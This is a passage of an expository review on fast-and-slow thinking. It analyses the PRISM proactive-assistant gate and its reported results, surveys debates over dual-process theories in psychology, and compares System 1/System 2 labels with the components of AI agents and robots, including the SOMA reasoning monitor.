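PRISM uses recent events to estimate the probability that the user needs help, $p_{\text{need}}$, and the probability that the user would accept an offer of help, $p_{\text{accept}}$. These can differ because a user may need help but be too busy to accept it, or may accept a harmless suggestion without needing help.

Let $C_{\text{FA}}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of missing a chance to help. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the agent speaks, it pays only when the user rejects the offer, so the expected cost is

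$$(1 - p_{\text{accept}})\,C_{\text{FA}}$$

If it stays silent, it pays only when the user needed help and would have accepted it:

$$p_{\text{accept}}\,p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{FN}}$$

The agent should speak when the first cost is no greater than the second. Collecting the terms with $p_{\text{accept}}$ on one side gives the gate:

$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{FN}}}$$

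The right-hand side is a threshold that falls as the need for help becomes more likely or failing to help becomes more harmful, and rises as interruptions become more harmful. The paper's appendix gives an inverted version of the gate, but the main text and Fu and colleagues' conference slides use the form above.

Suppose a missed chance costs twice as much as a false alarm, so $C_{\text{FA}} = 1$ and $C_{\text{FN}} = 2$, and the agent estimates a 40% chance that the user would accept. The right decision depends on how likely the user is to need help:

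| | Need is 0.9 | Need is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of speaking | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected cost of silence | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Threshold for acceptance | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Better choice | Speak | Stay silent |

The agent can be right to speak even when the user will probably refuse, because in this example a refusal does little harm compared with a missed chance to help.

The derivation multiplies $p_{\text{accept}}$ by $p_{\text{need}}$ to get the probability that the user both needs help and would accept it, which is valid only if the two are independent given what the agent has observed. They often aren't, since people are more willing to accept help when they need it. In the extreme case, a user accepts exactly when help is needed. If both probabilities are 0.4 and the costs are the same as before, the threshold is 0.56, so PRISM stays silent. But the true probability that help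 is both needed and acceptable is 0.4, not the 0.16 given by multiplying. The expected cost is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ for staying silent and 0.6 for speaking, so the agent should have spoken. The gate therefore stays silent too often when need and acceptance are positively correlated. A designer could avoid this by training the model to estimate the joint probability directly.

### Training the two probabilities

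The gate puts both probabilities into a formula, so their calibration matters, not just their ranking. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples from a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They ranked the larger model's examples with the score

$$y_{\text{accept}} - (q_{\text{need}} - y_{\text{need}})^2 - (q_{\text{accept}} - y_{\text{accept}})^2$$

Here each $y$ is 1 if the user needed or accepted help, respectively, and 0 if not, and each $q$ is DeepSeek-R1's estimate. The last term applies only when DeepSeek-R1 predicted a need. Suppose it estimates 0.9 for need and 0.8 for acceptance. The example scores 0.95 if the user needed and accepted help, and −1.45 if the user did neither. The researchers kept 1,800 high-ranking examples, less than a third of the original training set.

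This selection raised precision from 72.4% to 77.1%, compared with training on unfiltered data. Fu and colleagues report that F1 rose from 76.1 to 86.6, but the precision and recall published beside the first figure give an F1 of 84.0, so the real gain was probably between two and three points.

Applying a temperature correction to each probability reduced the calibration error from 21.5% to 12.2% for need and from 13.2% to 7.4% for acceptance. The correction can alter decisions here because the gate compares one corrected probability with a threshold computed from the other. However, the share of rejected offers fell by only about one percentage point in one test and two in another.

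Without PRISM's training or any correction, the dynamic threshold did worse than a fixed one:

| Rule, with untrained Qwen3-8B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak if acceptance is at least 0.5 | 72.0% | 92.4% | 80.7 |
| Threshold based on costs alone | 59.7% | 38.5% | 46.8 |
| Threshold based on costs and need | 68.3% | 72.4% | 70.3 |

The fixed rule doesn't use the estimate of need, so errors in that estimate can't affect it. Fu and colleagues write that the dynamic threshold does better once the probabilities are calibrated. This is plausible, but their tables don't include the trained model with a fixed threshold of 0.5, which would be the natural way to check.

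### Thinking longer about close decisions

PRISM's fast pass estimates both probabilities. If the acceptance estimate is within a set margin of the threshold, the agent runs one slower reasoning pass before it decides. With a margin of 0.1, the first case in the worked example triggers the slow pass, because the acceptance estimate of 0.40 is 0.04 above the threshold. In the second case, the same estimate is 0.31 below the threshold, so the agent stays silent without running the slow pass.

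Distance from the threshold is a rough measure of how useful more thinking would be, but it ignores how much is at stake. If both kinds of mistake were a hundred times more harmful, the threshold and the distance from it would stay the same, so the agent would spend no more time thinking about the decision.

Fu and colleagues compared three versions of the trained agent, all of which had 100% recall. The last column gives the time within which the agent made 95% of its decisions.

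| Version | Precision | F1 | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass only | 71.1% | 83.1 | 510 | 176 ms |
| Slow pass for every event | 75.2% | 86.8 | 693 | 312 ms |
| Slow pass near the threshold | 78.8% | 88.2 | 541 | 196 ms |

The third version sent about 11% of events to the slow pass. It took only 20 milliseconds longer than the fast version and did better than reasoning slowly about every event. If this is right, the slow pass must have spoiled some good decisions that were far from the threshold.

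The saving in time is better supported than the gain in quality. The paper reports an F1 of 86.8 for the slow-only version, but that version's precision and recall give 85.8. More importantly, another table in the paper gives the third version an F1 of 84.4, apparently with the same settings, which would put it below the slow-only version. The improvement also depended heavily on how much missed chances counted relative to false alarms. When a missed chance counted twice as much as a false alarm, the slow pass near the threshold raised precision by almost eight percentage points. At the three other ratios tested, it raised precision by about three points at most.

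### Comparison with other models

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues replaced the original judge with a majority vote of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report an F1 of 86.6 for PRISM, 20 points higher than the best model from the original study.

That 20-point gain isn't reliable, because the scores come from different judges. The scores for GPT-4o and four other models match to the second decimal those Lu and colleagues got with the original judge. The choice of judge, and perhaps the wording of the prompt, can change scores greatly. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 73.3 in PRISM's comparison but 26.1 when Liu and colleagues tested it with the original judge.

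The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is much fairer. Fu and colleagues also had seven volunteers, including students of programming, marketing and business, judge 229 events:

| Agent | Judge | Offers rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Three models | 27.6% | 83.3 |
| PRISM | Three models | 22.9% | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | People | 29.7% | 82.1 |
| PRISM | People | 25.9% | 84.9 |

The three models agreed with the volunteers' majority on 89.1% of events, well above chance. The human check is especially useful because DeepSeek-R1 was PRISM's teacher, its competitor and one of its judges. PRISM's lead of about three points remained after this check, which is a good result for a much smaller model. However, the volunteers were judging descriptions of events, not interruptions to their own work.

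### Better timing or better offers?

PRISM is meant to stay silent when an offer would be unwelcome, but it hardly ever stayed silent in the main comparison. Its precision of 77.05%, recall of 98.88% and accuracy of 76.39% match offers at 231 of 233 events, with 178 accepted and 53 rejected, and two silences, both when the user needed help. The volunteers' results imply nearly the same pattern, with offers at 227 of 229 events. PRISM was no more restrained than DeepSeek-R1, so its lead must have come from making better offers.

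Fu and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs both probabilities by fixing $p_{\text{need}}$ at 1, so that only acceptance mattered. Precision fell from 77% to 46%, which they took as evidence that it needs both. But fixing need at 1 lowers the threshold, which can only add offers, and the full agent already spoke at all but two events. Two extra offers couldn't lower precision by 31 points, so something else must also have changed.

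Some evidence suggests that the gate can make the agent hold back. The published percentages imply that the agent stayed silent at about a third of events in separate runs with four cost ratios. As the cost assigned to a false alarm rose from 0.25 to 1.2 times that of a missed chance, precision rose from 70.4% to 76.8% and recall fell from 100% to 89.6%. The formula predicts this trade-off, and a designer can adjust it without retraining the model. Fu and colleagues don't explain why the agent was so much quieter in these runs than in the main comparison.

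ProactiveBench may be a poor test of whether an agent knows when to stay silent. According to Liu and colleagues, only about 24% of its test events require an offer, and silence is acceptable at about half. But annotators rejected every suggestion at only about 14% of events, so an agent that always makes a sensible suggestion can do well without judging when to speak.

Liu and colleagues' system supports this explanation. They used a small network, instead of the language model, to decide when to speak. The network represents the user's activity as a graph of events, files, programs and searches. For each event, it estimates whether an offer is worthwhile and picks the items the offer should be about. A language model then writes the offer. The change raised F1 for all 14 language models tested, by an average of 16.7 points.

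Most of the benefit seems to come from what the agent offered. The average F1 fell by 3.2 points when the language model spoke at every event but still received the selected items, and by 8.6 points when the timing stayed the same but random items replaced the selected ones. Timing was also hard to predict. Given one event that required an offer and one that did not, the network scored the first higher 74% of the time, and the best language model trained for this job did so 67% of the time.

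The greatest practical advantage of Liu and colleagues' network is its speed. Speed matters because a gate for unrequested help has to run all the time, even through long periods when nothing happens. The network takes 11 milliseconds per event, while a small language model that writes out a suggestion before deciding takes almost four seconds. PRISM is much faster than the small model, but it still runs an 8-billion-parameter language model at every event.

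*Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) also puts a quick gate in front of a slower component, in this case for phone assistants. On a different benchmark, its agent scored 91.3% for deciding when to intervene, with a false detection rate of 0.8%, compared with 83.8% and 2.8% for an ordinary language model. The agent was trained on that benchmark's training examples, while the other model only had examples in its prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the training rather than the gate.

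### Waiting for a better moment

PRISM treats every event as a final choice between speaking and staying silent, but a real assistant can stay silent now and speak a minute later. Tang and colleagues therefore compare the value of speaking now with the full value of staying silent, which includes the chance to observe more and intervene later.

The option to wait can reverse PRISM's decision. In the worked example with a need of 0.9, speaking had a loss of 0.60 and silence a loss of 0.72, so the agent spoke. If the next minute would reveal whether the user wanted help, and the delay had a loss of 0.10, waiting would be by far the best choice. Reasoning for longer can't supply this information, because the user hasn't yet done the thing that would reveal it. Doom's closed doors posed a similar problem, although the agent there had to act, rather than wait, to learn more.

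Fu and colleagues point out that missed help does more harm as a deadline approaches, while an interruption bothers users less when they are visibly stuck. PRISM keeps its penalties for missed help and for interruptions fixed throughout an interaction. Someone also has to choose those penalties, and a ratio that suits one user may irritate another.

An agent should rule out some actions before weighing their consequences. Tang and colleagues do not let an agent act without the user's permission, however useful it expects the action to be, though it can still ask for permission. PRISM's gate is reasonable for offers that a user can decline, but it would be unsafe as the only rule for an agent that sends messages or spends money.

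Learning from real users is harder than learning from a benchmark because an agent finds out whether an offer is welcome only by making it. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent trained on visible acceptances will favour situations where people readily say yes and may overlook others who would benefit. PRISM's training includes a standard correction that gives extra weight to offers made in situations where the agent seldom speaks. This correction can't help where the agent has never spoken, because there are no responses to weight.

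## Is the two-system account of human thinking itself sound?

Psychologists agree that people answer some questions at once and have to work out others, but they disagree about whether this takes two kinds of mental process and how the two would interact. Kahneman called System 1 and System 2 "useful fictions" and meant them only as shorthand. Critics think the terms group properties that don't belong together, which can make the shorthand misleading.

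### From two systems to two types

Stanovich, who had introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" with West, later stopped using them. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, explained that "System 1" sounds like a single system, but fast thinking covers many separate abilities, from recognising faces to practised habits. Some theorists had also tied the labels to the claim that people have an old mind, much like an animal's, and a newer, distinctively human one. Evans and Stanovich went back to the older terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" processes, which don't imply a particular number of systems.

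They also cut the definition down to a few properties. Type 2 processes need working memory, the small mental store that holds the intermediate results of 17 × 24. They also let people think about situations that aren't real. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on this debate, gives the example of someone who wonders whether a thrown stone would bring down an apple. They can picture the apple falling without coming to believe that it has fallen. Type 1 processes run by themselves once something triggers them, and they don't need working memory. Evans and Stanovich treat the other familiar properties as mere correlates:

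| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Runs by itself, needs no working memory | Needs working memory, allows hypothetical thinking |
| Common but not necessary | Fast, parallel, unconscious, associative, biased | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, correct |

On this definition, a quick answer may still come from casual Type 2 thinking. A Type 1 answer may well be right, especially where long practice has taught a person which cues to trust. It is more likely to be wrong where other people arrange the cues for their own benefit, as supermarkets do with their shelves. The revision keeps mental effort, the property Kahneman had found most useful, and gives most of the other properties a lesser role.

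### Do the properties come in two bundles?

The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories were unclear and short of evidence. Their main objection was that the properties assigned to each system don't reliably occur together. If the properties vary independently, we can't infer from a thought's speed whether it was unconscious or effortless, and there is no reason to speak of two systems. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer later pointed out that six either-or properties can combine in $2^6 = 64$ ways, of which a strict two-system theory allows only two.

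Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, summarise an attack they had made earlier that year on four of the properties: whether a process is conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable. They argue that nobody has ever shown these to be correlated, that there are good reasons to think they aren't, and that each is incoherent in itself. They conclude that psychologists should abandon the division into two types. The essay on working memory retells several of their examples:

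- A skilled typist doesn't consciously monitor each keystroke, but never starts typing without intending to.
- People can learn some tasks unconsciously, without being able to state the rule, but this can take longer than learning the rule in words.
- In the bat-and-ball puzzle, people can't stop "10 cents" from coming to mind, and no experiment has made them think of 8 or 13 cents first. Yet the answer occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the puzzle, so the process is both uncontrollable and intentional.

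The last example is awkward for Kahneman's account, which uses the puzzle as one of its standard illustrations of System 1. As for incoherence, a person whose choice is swayed by an unnoticed cue is conscious of the choice but not of the influence, so the question of whether the process is conscious has no single answer.

These examples prove that the properties don't always occur together, but not that they are uncorrelated. Height and weight are correlated even though some tall people are light. Settling the matter would require measuring all four properties across a large, representative sample of mental processes. Melnikoff and Bargh are right that the defenders have no such study, but they don't have one either.

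### What the defenders reply

Evans and Stanovich replied to the earlier critics that nobody had claimed a perfect match, and that no theory in psychology could meet a standard that allows only two combinations out of 64. They argued that a dual-process theory needs only one property that separates the two types. In 2018, they and three other theorists gave Melnikoff and Bargh much the same reply, and called the long list of properties outdated.

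Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a defining property which need not correlate with anything else can't generate predictions. This goes too far. If Type 2 thinking needs working memory, then filling working memory with another task should disrupt it and leave Type 1 thinking alone. Experimenters have tested this with arguments like the following, where people have to decide whether the conclusion follows:

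| Argument | Conclusion follows? | Conclusion believable? | People who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No police dogs are vicious. Some highly trained dogs are vicious. So some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| No nutritional things are inexpensive. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. | Yes | No | 56% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No | Yes | 71% |
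| No millionaires are hard workers. Some rich people are hard workers. So some millionaires are not rich people. | No | No | 10% |

Both logic and belief affect people's answers to reasoning problems. Evans and Stanovich accept that this alone shows only two influences, which a single process could weigh against each other. Better evidence comes from experiments that add time pressure or a memory task. Logical accuracy then falls, while the effect of belief grows. If the time pressure or memory task only made the problems harder, people would guess more, and both logic and belief would matter less. Something that needs time and working memory evidently limits the effect of belief.

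That still falls short of proving that there are two kinds of process. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their final model looks much like the single-process theory they reject, and that they bring back distinctions they had given up. Melnikoff and Bargh make a similar complaint, and quote passages in which the defenders still describe Type 1 thinking as fast, effortless and autonomous all at once.

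The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The defenders accept that the properties need not go together, and that many researchers and policy experts wrongly assume they do. Melnikoff and Bargh accept that they may have criticised a view held by most dual-process theorists but not all. Neither side defends the version most readers outside psychology have learned, in which all the listed properties go together.

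### Answering twice

Psychologists also disagree about what slow thinking does. In the traditional account, someone who solves the bat-and-ball puzzle first thinks of 10 cents, then deliberates and corrects it to 5. Psychologists test this with *two-response* experiments. People first give whatever answer comes to mind, usually with a tight deadline, a memory task, or both. They then see the problem again with no time limit. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used both the deadline and the memory task to minimise deliberation in the first answer.

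Corrections turned out to be uncommon. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews these experiments and reports that people who reach the right answer have, more often than not, already given it at the first attempt. This finding applies only to people who get the problem right, and many others fall for the tempting answer. The pattern also appears outside logic. People who decide after reflection that it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five have typically made the same choice under pressure.

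In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, which De Neys cites, limiting people's ability to deliberate lowered their accuracy on a wide range of classic reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. They still gave about five-sixths as many correct answers, though some of those may have been lucky guesses.

People who get a problem wrong also tend to sense that something is amiss. Suppose one tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and another holds 100 marbles, 9 of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. They typically make this choice more slowly and less confidently than when the large tray has 11 red marbles and is the better option. Several experiments found this even when people had little chance to deliberate, although a few studies did not.

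So slow thinking seems to correct fast thinking less often than Kahneman's readers would expect, and may do more to justify answers than to correct them. In a further study by Bago and De Neys, people who gave the right answer at the first attempt often struggled to explain it, while those who were right after deliberating could usually say why. De Neys suggests that correct intuitions come from practice, since most adults learned about fractions at school. Such intuitions would then be a modest version of the chess master's skill, but De Neys admits there is little direct evidence for this explanation.

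The findings also weaken one of the older arguments for two types of thinking. Evans and Stanovich pointed out that people with greater cognitive ability do better on problems that call for Type 2 thinking. More recent studies suggest that many of these people have better intuitions to begin with.

There are two reasons for caution. First, people may deliberate a little before giving their first answer. Stricter deadlines and harder memory tasks usually leave the results unchanged, but no theory specifies how many seconds count as deliberation, so De Neys concedes that experiments can never rule this out completely. Second, people may reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, for instance by noticing that a conclusion repeats words from the premises. De Neys doubts that this could explain results across so many kinds of problem, but regards the question as open.

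#### When more thinking doesn't help

Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong*, summarise this research for people who design public policy. Telling people to stop and think improves their answers only slightly. Paying them for correct answers doesn't help much either, even when the sums are large, and it makes their answers worse on some problems. In a large meta-analysis by Beucler and colleagues, longer deliberation mostly helped people who were not very biased to start with. The most biased people were hardly more likely to correct a wrong first answer if they thought for longer.

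People in two-response experiments usually choose how long to think. If they did so in these studies, the meta-analysis can't show the effect of making them think longer. The experiments with instructions and payments are better evidence of this, and they also found small gains. Beucler and De Neys recommend that policymakers put more work into improving people's intuitions instead of relying on deliberation to fix them.

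### How can a mind know when to deliberate?

De Neys also thinks the traditional account has a logical flaw. Suppose only slow thinking can produce the answer "5 cents". Fast thinking produces "10 cents", which is wrong, so slow thinking should take over. But a person can't notice that the two answers conflict until they have worked out the second one, which already requires deliberation. A gate in an AI agent has the same difficulty.

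De Neys considers several ways out and rejects them all:

- *Slow thinking monitors fast thinking with little effort.* If light monitoring can find the right answer, the problem never needed hard thinking. If it can't, it has nothing to compare with "10 cents".
- *A third system compares the two answers.* It still has to wait for the slow one.
- *Both kinds of thinking always run.* This wastes effort on easy questions, and every quick answer would have to wait for a check.
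- *People never switch unless something outside prompts them.* This explains the errors, but not how some people get the puzzle right unaided.

His own solution is that fast thinking can produce both answers, each with a certain strength. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two strengths, between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

and deliberation starts when $U$ rises above a threshold. Take the marbles again, with a threshold of 0.6. Someone who feels drawn to the large tray with a strength of 0.9 and to the small one with 0.2 has an uncertainty of 0.3, and picks the large tray straight away. For someone else the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7. Their uncertainty is 0.9, so they stop to think. Once they have compared 10% with 9%, the pull of the large tray might drop to 0.2. Uncertainty then falls to 0.5, and they stop deliberating and choose the small tray.

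The model explains how people can switch to deliberation and how they can fail to. When a wrong intuition is strong and its rival is weak, uncertainty stays too low for them to start deliberating. When a problem is completely new and the person has no intuitions about it, both strengths are 0, uncertainty is 1, and the person has to deliberate.

The formula is only a sketch. As De Neys points out, two weak intuitions of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests multiplying $U$ by both strengths, so that conflicts between strong intuitions produce more uncertainty. But this would break the model's treatment of new problems, because with both strengths at 0 the uncertainty would also be 0 and deliberation would never start.

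#### Objections to the model

Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, object that De Neys's model leaves out much of what psychologists already know about how people monitor their confidence and regulate their effort. De Neys largely accepts this. His model needs a better account of why people give up on a problem they can't solve. One candidate is Ackerman's earlier proposal that people settle for less confidence the longer they think.

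Other researchers suggest that people deliberate when an answer comes to mind with difficulty or doesn't feel right. De Neys replies that this doesn't explain why the answer feels wrong. His own model partly weakens this reply, because it allows a single weak intuition to start deliberation with no rival answer present. That would explain why people deliberate over hesitant guesses, but not why some doubt "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, since that answer comes to mind easily and feels right. De Neys's argument for a competing intuition is much more persuasive in that case.

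Sherman and Klein (2023) question whether the model is still simple enough, and whether any result could refute it. They would drop the assumption that fast thinking always comes first, and test case by case which properties a process has. Stanovich and Maggie Toplak object that they long ago stopped tying correct answers exclusively to slow thinking. De Neys disputes only how long ago this happened.

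In his reply to the critics, De Neys goes further and agrees with Melnikoff and Bargh that no evidence shows the two types of thinking differ in kind rather than degree. His model doesn't require a difference in kind, and he defends the two-system vocabulary as a helpful way to organise research. This is close to what Kahneman meant by a useful fiction.

### Findings that failed to replicate

Some of the research in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* has held up badly. One chapter relies on *priming* studies, in which a cue that people barely notice changes what they do. In the best-known study, which Bargh and two colleagues published in 1996, students walked more slowly down a corridor after making sentences from words associated with old age. Kahneman wrote of such studies that "disbelief is not an option". In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with automatic timing and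 found no effect. They could produce the effect only when the experimenters expected the students to walk slowly. Kahneman later acknowledged that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants.

The book also presents mental effort as drawing on a shared supply of energy, so that self-control on one task leaves less for the next, an effect psychologists call *ego depletion*. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested this on over 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. A larger test in 2021 found an effect only slightly bigger.

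Neither failure refutes the basic distinction between automatic and effortful thinking. The slow-walking study was meant to show how far unnoticed cues control behaviour. Even without that result, people still finish "bread and..." without trying. Depletion is a claim about fatigue after a task, whereas Kahneman's main evidence for limited mental effort came from people doing two tasks at the same time.

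The weak results from time-pressure experiments matter more, because these experiments directly test the division of labour between fast and slow thinking. Early experiments suggested that people are generous by instinct and become selfish when they reflect. Several later replications found no such effect, and in a meta-analysis that De Neys cites, pushing people towards intuition increased generous choices by an average of only 3.1%.

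## How well do the parts of an AI agent match System 1 and System 2?

An engineer can build an agent with a fast part and a slow part whether or not the human mind is divided the same way. Calling those parts System 1 and System 2 implies that they resemble two kinds of human thinking closely enough for findings about people to apply to them. For most agents the resemblance is weak. The two parts usually differ in speed, but they share few of the other properties of their human counterparts, and designers disagree about which components count as System 1 and which as System 2.

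### One technology under both names

*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) calls LLMs "System 1 machines by design" because they learn statistical associations from large amounts of text. Roitman calls LLMs "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write their output one token at a time and can reason in steps.

Abramski and colleagues and Roitman both describe the technology accurately, but they disagree because the former go by how a model stores knowledge and the latter by how it produces an answer. The traditional lists put associative thinking under System 1 and serial thinking under System 2, but an LLM is associative and serial at once. Critics of dual-process theory object that the properties listed for each system don't reliably occur together in humans, and they clearly don't in LLMs.

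Roitman's criterion also works poorly for short answers. An LLM that replies only "yes" needs little more computation than a decision model. Many open decision models are themselves existing LLMs with a small scoring network attached, so the criterion would place the same LLM in System 2 when it writes and in System 1 when it scores options.

The names also refer to different parts in different agents. In SOFAI's planning version, a language model is System 1 and a conventional planning program is System 2. In DPT-Agent, Zhang and colleagues made the language model System 2 and a finite-state machine System 1. Robot designers usually use System 1 to mean a motor policy. *Video2Act* (2025) treats a video-generation model as System 2, partly because running it takes a lot of computation.

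*LeVERB* (2025) describes a humanoid robot whose vision-language model, called System 2, sends a list of numbers to a motor policy, called System 1. The motor policy receives these numbers, the state of the robot's body and its own previous action, but no camera image. GR00T N1 has a similar arrangement. In humans, recognising a face or an object at a glance is a standard example of System 1 thinking, but in these robots that ability belongs to System 2.

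Researchers who build computer models of the mind have been more cautious. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) discusses Soar, a long-running model of this kind. John Laird, one of Soar's developers, considered two ways of matching its levels of processing to System 1 and System 2. He rejected one as too simple and concluded that the two categories could not readily be matched to Soar's levels without further analysis.

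### Comparing the properties

The table sets what psychologists say about people beside the agents from earlier sections.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick answers come to mind at once, and slow ones take seconds or minutes | Fast parts take from 5 milliseconds (Helix's motor commands) to 2.2 seconds (SOFAI's "fast" planner, which is slower than one of its "slow" planners) |
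| Effort | Two effortful tasks disrupt each other | Two reasoning models can run side by side on separate processors, at a cost in electricity and money |
| Working memory | Slow thinking needs a small store that fills up quickly | Written reasoning provides a store of thousands of tokens, and fast parts can read long histories too |
| How the fast part learns | Practice makes effortful skills automatic | Sometimes from the slow part, as in Expert Iteration, but often from human demonstrations, a scripted expert or a programmer |
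| Shared substrate | One brain does both kinds of thinking | One network in two modes, two networks, or a network and a hand-written program |
| Supervision | Slow thinking checks fast thinking, often lightly, and a feeling of doubt can start slow thinking | A fixed rule, a separate module, the slow part or the fast part |

Working memory matters most in this comparison because Evans and Stanovich use it to define slow thinking. A reasoning model that works out 17 × 24 can write down 340 and 68 before it adds them, so the text holds intermediate results as a person's working memory would. But the text isn't as tightly limited as human working memory, whose small capacity makes two hard tasks interfere with each other.

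People and reasoning models also differ when their thinking is cut short. A person usually has a quick answer before starting to deliberate, and it is often right, but a reasoning model working alone may have no answer until it writes one. This is why the model that Wen and colleagues stopped early did so badly.

Kahneman's System 1 runs all the time. Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out that a reasoning model deliberates when it receives a query but doesn't keep activating and recombining ideas between queries. Designers of proactive assistants schedule extra runs, but a timer or an event in the surrounding software starts them.

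In some designs, the two systems differ only in how much computation they use. *Hi Robot* (2025) describes a robot in which a vision-language model breaks a spoken request into steps and a motor policy carries out each one. The paper compares the two to Kahneman's systems, but states that the separation into two models "is not fundamental". It suggests merging them into one model and distinguishing the two systems only when that model runs. CogRouter and current commercial models, which vary how much reasoning they do at each step, already work roughly this way.

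Abramski and colleagues tested whether a single LLM contains two distinct structures of knowledge. They first built three networks of words to represent people's knowledge. One stood for System 1 and was built from the free associations of thousands of volunteers to about 12,000 cue words. It links "doctor" to "sick", "cure" and "hospital", for example. The other two stood for System 2. One linked each word to the words in its definition, and the other linked words by category, such as "doctor" and "neurologist". The researchers then built the same three networks from the answers of two small LLMs, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

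The human networks were too different to merge without losing information, but the LLMs' networks could be merged without loss. Gender stereotypes were weaker in the human System 2 networks than in the human associations, while the LLMs showed no consistent pattern. Abramski and colleagues conclude that human and machine cognition differ fundamentally.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The "human" definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database compiled by experts, not from the volunteers who supplied the associations. The study may therefore partly compare careful editing with the unedited output of two small models. Neither LLM was a reasoning model, so the study also can't show whether step-by-step reasoning would have changed the result.

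### SOMA: a fast model that watches a slow one

In Kahneman's account, fast thinking makes suggestions and slow thinking checks them. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reverses these roles. While a slow reasoning model works on a problem, the fast component, a decision model called Jev, reads its reasoning as it appears and looks for signs of trouble. The paper tests two kinds of trouble. In the first, the reasoning model keeps rechecking an answer without any particular doubt about it. In the second, it keeps trying to answer a question after identifying that necessary information is missing.

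The monitoring works as follows:

1. After every 256 tokens or so, the reasoning model pauses at a line break.
2. Jev reads the problem, the recent reasoning and a statement describing the unwanted behaviour. It returns the probability $p$ that the statement is true.
3. The controller updates a running score:

$$S \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; S + \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right\}$$

4. When $S$ first rises above zero, the controller inserts a reminder that asks the reasoning model to consider whether its recent checks are useful. It then resets $S$ to zero.
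5. If $S$ later reaches a threshold, the controller ends the reasoning. The model then has to give its answer or decline the question.

A probability above 0.5 raises the score and one below 0.5 lowers it, so later checks can cancel a single false alarm. With Qwen3-8B, the threshold for unanswerable questions was 4. Three checks in a row at 0.8 would reach it, since each adds about 1.39. The threshold for needless rechecking was 0.25, which one check at 0.57 would reach. Qian and colleagues set these thresholds on practice problems to limit how many correct results would be lost by stopping early.

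| | Qwen3-8B alone | With SOMA | R1-Distill-Llama-8B alone | With SOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary problems | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Change in tokens on those problems | – | −36% | – | −16% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| Answerable questions wrongly declined | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |

SOMA shortened the reasoning without lowering average accuracy on ordinary problems. It also made both models decline many more unanswerable questions, though they wrongly declined two to three times as many answerable ones. The token counts leave out Jev's work, and Qian and colleagues didn't measure elapsed time, so the full saving is unknown.

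Most of the effect came from stopping the model rather than prompting it to reflect. In a test on part of the data, reminders alone cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 16%, compared with 42% for the full system. They hardly changed how often it declined unanswerable questions and did not make the other model decline more of them.

Qian and colleagues justify SOMA's design with research on metacognition, in which quick feelings of rightness or conflict help people decide whether to keep thinking. In De Neys's model, likewise, deliberation stops once the uncertainty between competing intuitions has fallen far enough. SOMA contradicts Kahneman's simple picture but fits other work in the same field. Designers can find support in psychology for either a slow or a fast supervisor, so the analogy doesn't determine which to build.

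### Does the analogy predict how agents behave?

The analogy would still be useful if it predicted an agent's mistakes, and early evidence suggested that it might. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave LLMs the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has puzzles like the bat and the ball, and "semantic illusions", questions with a false detail that people tend to miss. A well-known example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. GPT-3 made errors that closely resembled those of human intuition.

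Hagendorff and Fabi also reported in a later version of the paper, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), that ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided these human-like errors. Like the earlier model, both predict text one token at a time, so someone who classified LLMs as System 1 machines because of this design would not have predicted the difference. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a human-like bias can disappear quickly from one model to the next.

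#### Nudging shopping agents

A newer pair of experiments tested a more specific prediction about *digital nudges*, website features that steer people's choices without removing any options. Some researchers call a nudge automatic if people can accept it without thinking, as with a preselected product, and reflective if it works only when people take in information, such as a label about other customers' opinions. If reasoning in an LLM resembles slow human thinking, it should weaken automatic nudges and strengthen reflective ones.

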